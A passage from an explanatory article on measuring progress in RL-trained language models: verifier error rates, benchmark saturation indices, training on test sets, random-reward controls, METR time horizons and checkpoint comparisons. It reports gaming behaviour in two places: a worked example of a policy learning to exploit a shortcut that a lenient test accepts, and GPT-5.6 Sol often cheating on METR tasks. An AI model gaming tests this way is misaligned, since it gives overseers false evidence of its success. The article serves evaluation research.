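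The auditors should score every checkpoint in a training run with the same corrections. If the corrected curve rises where the original was flat, the old test had saturated. If it is just as flat, the faulty items did not cause the plateau.

### The same faults in a training reward

Many RL runs use tests and answer keys like these as rewards, where a faulty item can change what the model learns. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it.

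They describe a verifier, the program that assigns the reward, by how often it accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. The difference is

J = (share of correct solutions accepted) − (share of wrong solutions accepted)

A perfect verifier has J = 1. One that ignores correctness has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones has a negative J. With GRPO and large groups, correct rollouts have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by

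J / sqrt(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of rollouts that receive a reward of 1. Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and half the rollouts are correct. Then J is 0.6, q is 0.4 and the gap is 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. The model still learns in the right direction, at about 61% of the speed. If J is negative, the gap is negative too, and training makes correct solutions rarer.

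Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the reward while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy. Two passes through the training data are enough to show whether accuracy rises or falls, but not to confirm that prediction.

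When a verifier rejects correct solutions, it slows learning late in training, which resembles a plateau. In the theory, the failure rate eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if the verifier never rejects a correct solution, but only as the inverse of training time if it sometimes does. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore takes about 3.2 times as long in the first case and 10 times as long in the second. The false rejections keep the rewards varied even when nearly every solution is right, and because GRPO divides by that variation, the few real mistakes have less influence on training.

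The training logs would also be misleading. With a verifier that accepts 70% of correct solutions, the average reward levels off at 70% while the true success rate continues towards 100%. On a problem that the model always solves, about 94% of groups of eight attempts would still contain both passing and failing rewards. These groups look useful for training, but the reward differences within them come only from verifier errors.

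The analysis assumes errors are random, with fixed rates, but a faulty test usually makes the same mistake every time. If the tests require a function name that no rollout uses, they reject everything and J is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, and the main harm is wasted compute. A wrong answer key is worse, because it rejects every correct solution and accepts one particular error.

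The sail problem from the one-example experiment, with its inexact key of 12.8, is such a case. If 12.7 is counted as correct, the verifier at first accepted none of the model's correct answers and about 15% of its wrong ones, so J was about −0.15. Training on that problem still raised scores on other mathematics problems. The theory treats each problem separately, so it doesn't cover transfer between problems. A negative J on one item therefore doesn't mean that the whole run will get worse, although Rahman and colleagues found lower test scores when they corrupted half of Llama's answer key.

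Lenient tests are more dangerous in training than in evaluation, because the policy can learn to exploit them. Suppose a test accepts 60% of correct programs and every program that uses a certain shortcut. At first, 30% of rollouts are correct, 5% use the shortcut, and the rest are wrong and fail the test. The test therefore accepts 7% of wrong programs, and J, the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.53. If training changes the mix to 60% correct and 30% shortcuts, the test accepts 75% of wrong programs and J falls to −0.15. The unchanged test now favours wrong programs over correct ones, much as an overoptimized reward model does.

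A team can estimate J by drawing about 100 rollouts at random, having someone judge which are correct, and comparing the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect rollouts. The team needs to repeat the estimate at later checkpoints because the mix of wrong solutions changes as the policy learns, particularly if the training reward is rising and the held-out score isn't.

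## Tests that no longer separate models

A test can stop distinguishing between models even if every item on it is sound, because the items have become too easy or there are too few of them. Akhtar and colleagues measured how common this is. They selected 60 text-based benchmarks from developers' reports and highly cited papers, choosing ones with recent scores for several strong models. On their index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation.

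For a benchmark to be saturated rather than stagnant, the top models' scores must be near its ceiling as well as statistically indistinguishable. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which left almost no room for improvement. On LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, the top five were also within about a point of each other, but they scored around 79%. A better model could still score higher on LiveBench without any change to the test, unless faulty items account for the remaining 21 points.

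Both conditions depend on which models are being compared. MATH-500 is saturated for the leading models, but in the sail-problem experiment a 1.5B model's score on it rose from 36% to 74%.

### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s1 − s5) / sqrt((s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / m)

S = exp(−R²)

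S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Values of 0.7 and above count as high saturation, and 0.9 and above as very high. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of test items, n, instead of n itself as in the usual standard error, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

The choice of m has a large effect on the index. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 500 items. With m = 22.4, the square root of 500, the standard error is 8.6 points and the index is 0.95, which is very high. With m = 500, the standard error is 1.8 points and the index is 0.29, which is low.

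The same calculation applies to the five benchmarks the paper uses as case studies. The last two columns use the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all items | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 | 2.9 |
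| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated, even though its best and fifth-best models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart. So at least one of the 29 benchmarks still separates strong models.

Using the full item count would cause the opposite problem. If five models are equally good and their errors are independent, chance alone will spread their scores over about 2.3 times the standard error of one score. That gives an R of about 1.6 and an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark that can't separate the models would look unsaturated. With the square root of 500 as the item count instead of 500, the same five models give an index of about 0.89.

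The index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for classifying them. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of the number of items with the full number, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48% in the same category. The total of 29 therefore depends heavily on the default settings.

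The formula also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but the paper describes it as stagnating. The count of 29 therefore includes both tests on which models score near the maximum and tests on which they have stalled at similar but lower scores.

### What predicted saturation

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the clearest predictors in a regression that included the other benchmark properties.

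The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the scores stay at 92% and 90% while the test grows from 500 items to 10,000, the index falls from 0.95 to 0.78. A larger test measures more precisely, but the regression can't show that larger tests stay useful for longer.

Several features expected to prevent saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

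Akhtar and colleagues also reject the idea that keeping a test private prevents saturation. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A private test is still useful in a training run because the model is less likely to have already seen the answers.

### Training on the test itself

Another way to find out how much higher models could score on a test is to train one directly on it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They used GRPO to train one copy of each model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then evaluated both copies on the test problems.

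They define the *Oracle Performance Gap* as

(score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / (score after training on the test)

A large gap means that seeing the test problems gave the model an advantage. In this experiment, the gap was almost zero. DeepScaler is a collection of about 40,000 competition problems.

| Test and model | Before RL | RL on training problems | RL on test problems |
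|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |

The gap was also small with DAPO, with a Llama model, and on reading, medical and logic questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks may no longer measure further progress in RL.

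The MATH scores don't support that conclusion. The 3B model still failed 35% of the test after training on it, and the 7B model scored nine points higher, so the test had room to show improvement. The training had failed to fit the test problems. A model that can't fit the problems it trains on will show a gap near zero, however good the test is.

With these settings, the model is likely to fit the training problems only weakly. Training made five passes through the problems, with five rollouts per problem in each pass, for a total of 25 attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 22% chance of solving it at least once in 25 attempts, and RL can't reinforce a correct solution that the model never produces.

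A gap between training and held-out scores opens when RL fits its training problems more closely. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues described earlier, the training score was one point above the held-out score after 150 steps and 14 points above it after 450. A study that ended at step 150 would have found almost no advantage from having seen the problems.

Further results from *Rethinking RL Evaluation* support the same conclusion. The gap on MATH grew from about zero to 1.6% when the researchers used a tenth of the usual KL penalty, which lets the model move further from its starting point. They also trained separate 7B models on five levels of difficulty and scored each one on all five sets of training problems. According to the version published in 2026, the model trained on the hardest level beat the average of the other four by 9.1 points on its own problems. The models trained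 on the two easiest levels had advantages of 2.6 and 1.4 points on theirs. So seeing the problems helped, mainly where the models had the most left to learn.

Imitation training gave much larger gaps on MATH, of 22% and 35%, but it is a poor standard of comparison. Even the models trained to imitate solutions to the test problems scored only 40.0% and 64.2%, below the untrained models' 62.2% and 68.8%.

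For this control to be informative, the run on the test problems has to continue until its score is nearly perfect or stops rising. If it reaches 95% while the ordinary run stays at 65%, the test can register 30 more points, so something other than the test's ceiling stopped the ordinary run. If it also stalls at 65%, the problem is in the training or the model. If it stalls at 65% while a stronger model scores 90%, faulty items can't be the main cause. The copy trained on the test is only for diagnosis, and its scores don't measure its ability on new problems.

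### Training with random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested random rewards as a control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when training assigned rewards at random, compared with 29.1 points when it rewarded correct answers. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were right.

A random reward accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, so J, from the previous section, is zero and the model should not move towards either on average. Researchers disagree about why the model improves anyway. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can favour habits the model already has even when the reward is uninformative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the habit here as a code-like style of reasoning.

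Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The random-reward gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with three bad rewards: a coin flip, a reward for wrong answers instead of right ones, and a reward for the model's most common wrong answer. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with bad rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

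A low starting score may also have made the gain larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the original model gets with a good prompt, since better prompting requires no training. They quote a version of the *Spurious Rewards* abstract in which rewarding only the answer's format added 16.4 points. Chen, Li and colleagues, who ran the coin-flip experiments described in the section on entropy, also warn that small prompt changes can shift this model's starting score considerably.

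In the early experiments, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, which suggested that the effect was specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an exception. Its researchers trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. After 500 steps, accuracy on real problems had risen from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run, and other runs gained less. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. The model can't have learned mathematics from random tokens and random rewards, so the training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

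A random-reward run gives a more useful baseline than the starting score. Suppose a model rises from 50% to 75% and levels off, while a copy trained with random rewards reaches 71%. The correct rewards account for only four of the 25 points, and most of the rise comes from the model learning to use abilities it already had. The control has to start from the same model and use the same prompts and settings, because the size of the effect varies with all of them. It also needs several runs, since each random sequence of rewards can push the model in a different direction.

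### METR's time horizons at the edge of their range

A test can also stop separating the strongest models while still separating weaker ones. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

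In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours and notes that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

The estimated time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is sensitive to the fit when it is longer than most of the tasks tested. In a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length, the odds of success at length t are (h/t)^b, where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks.

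| Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 65% | 18 hours |
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |

A ten-point difference in the success rate on eight-hour tasks changes the horizon by a factor of 3.5. There are only five tasks at the longest lengths, so a single task can change the success rate there by 20 points.

Decisions about scoring can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to pass tasks by cheating, and METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

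| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the pace METR estimated for models released since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days). More runs of the same tasks would not settle the disagreement, which is about what counts as success.

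The statistical method also matters more near the top of a test's range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve fitting that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. An apparent slowdown of that size at the end of the trend is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

METR has not yet published a replacement measurement for the top of the range. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that, as of 6 October 2026, the latest update logged on METR's page was from May.

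Another test suite has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures how long a task a model can handle without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the fitted curve no longer matched the data well. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten made-up benchmarks for longer tasks. These give the curve points to fit at longer task lengths, but the resulting horizon depends on their assumed scores, and only real tasks of that length can check it.

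### Scores by difficulty band

One number for a whole test can hide a large change in the part that still has room. After training separate models on each difficulty level, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested them on new problems, with equal numbers from each level. These are the results for the 3B model:

| Model | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 92.5% | 22.5% | 69.0% |
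| Trained on the easiest problems | 97.5% | 32.5% | 72.0% |
| Trained on the hardest problems | 95.0% | 47.5% | 78.5% |

Training on the hardest problems raised the score on the hardest level by 25 points, while the average rose by 9.5. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so the 25-point gain amounts to 10 problems. The researchers also used this test to choose each model's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the gains. The 7B model's scores on the hardest level were more mixed, ranging from 47.5% to 55%.

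Splitting a score into difficulty bands shows where further attempts would be most useful, though it adds no information by itself. Suppose a test has 400 easy problems that a checkpoint solves 99% of the time and 100 hard ones that it solves 64% of the time, for an overall score of 92%. A later checkpoint solves 99.4% of the easy problems and 74.6% of the hard ones. With one attempt at each of the 500 problems, the overall gain is 2.4 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. If the team instead uses the same 500 attempts on the hard problems, five for each, the gain is 10.6 points, or about 3.6 standard errors. These standard errors account only for randomness in the model's answers, so the result applies only to these problems. A small sample of easy problems is still worth running, in case the model starts to fail them.

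A team has to estimate each problem's difficulty from something other than the scores being compared. Suppose it picks the problems that the first checkpoint failed in one attempt and gives them to a later checkpoint. If the first checkpoint's success rates on individual problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an unchanged model will solve a third of the chosen problems the next time, so the score on them appears to rise from 0% to 33%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each problem against written criteria. A separate set of attempts by the starting model would also work.

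Sorting problems into bands can also show how far a gain extends. In another experiment, the researchers trained on 2,000 closely related problems and sorted other problems by how much their text differed from the training set. The 7B model gained 7.3 points on the most similar fifth and 5.0 on the middle fifth, but lost 2.5 on the least similar fifth. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss is about two problems and could be chance. The steady fall across the groups is better evidence that the gain was concentrated on problems similar to the training set. A team that tested only on distant problems would see a flat curve even though the model had improved on similar ones.

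### Comparing checkpoints problem by problem

Miller's method of comparing checkpoints on each problem can reveal a difference that can't be established from the overall scores. For example, one checkpoint might score 90% on 500 problems and a later one 92%. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the difference would be only 1.1 standard errors.

Suppose the later checkpoint solves 14 problems that the earlier one failed and fails 4 that the earlier one solved, for a net gain of 10. Only the 18 problems that changed contribute to the standard error, which is about the square root of 18, or 4.2 problems. The gain is therefore about 2.4 standard errors. If 40 problems had improved and 30 had got worse, the scores would be the same, but the gain would be only 1.2 standard errors.

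The numbers of problems gained and lost are informative even when the score is flat. Gaining five problems and losing five suggests that the model has hardly changed. Gaining sixty and losing sixty could mean that the model is learning some things and forgetting others, or only that its answers vary a lot between runs. Running the same checkpoint twice shows how many problems change by chance.

Comparing models problem by problem can't remove the variation between training runs. Xue and colleagues (2023), cited by Akhtar and colleagues, found that changing only the random seed or the data split can produce statistically significant differences between language models. The 1.5-point spread in fitted ceilings among ScaleRL's three identical runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With one run per recipe, this variation alone gives the difference between two recipes a standard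 error of about 1.3 points, however long the test is. With three runs per recipe, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points.

A team can find out whether a particular model is still improving by comparing checkpoints from that model's single training run. It needs repeated runs to find out whether the recipe generally levels off where that model did, or whether a different recipe would do better.

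### Harder problems and a link to the old scores

When most scores are near the maximum, the test needs harder problems. Changing the rules in existing problems is faster than writing new ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems so that each one stated a false rule, such as average speed being time divided by distance, and asked the model to apply it. The RL-trained 7B model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

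Rewriting the problems gives scores room to rise again, but the new test partly measures whether a model will follow a strange instruction instead of the rule it knows. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 5% unsolvable and 7% ambiguous. Telling whether RL had helped or hurt would require scores from the untrained models on the same problems.

Scores on a new test also can't be compared directly with scores on the old one, since a model that gets 50% on hard problems may be better than one that gets 90% on easy ones. Within a training run, the simplest solution is to keep the old checkpoints and run them on the new test. METR did something similar when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares its estimates for the same models before and after the change. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and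 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so no single conversion factor could have translated the old estimates into new ones. If METR had run only new models on the new suite, the trend would have mixed real progress with the effect of changing the tasks.

If an old model is no longer available, its score on a new test can be estimated using problems that appear in both the old and new tests. Suppose model A scored 90% on the old test. Model B takes a new test that mixes old and new problems, and scores 95% on the old ones and 50% on the new ones. If the log-odds of success equal a model's ability minus a problem's difficulty, B's log-odds are about 2.9 lower on the new problems than on the old ones. The same drop would give A a score of about 32% on the new problems. B would then lead A by 18 points on the new problems, compared with 5 points on the old ones.

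This estimate is fragile because B's score on the shared problems is so close to the maximum. With 100 shared problems, B's 95% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Shifting B's score by that much either way changes A's estimated score on the new problems from 32% to about 21% or 41%. Shared problems that both models solve about half the time would make the estimate much more precise, so a team should choose such problems before the old test saturates. They must also stay out of the training data, since a model that has memorized them will make the new problems look harder than they are.
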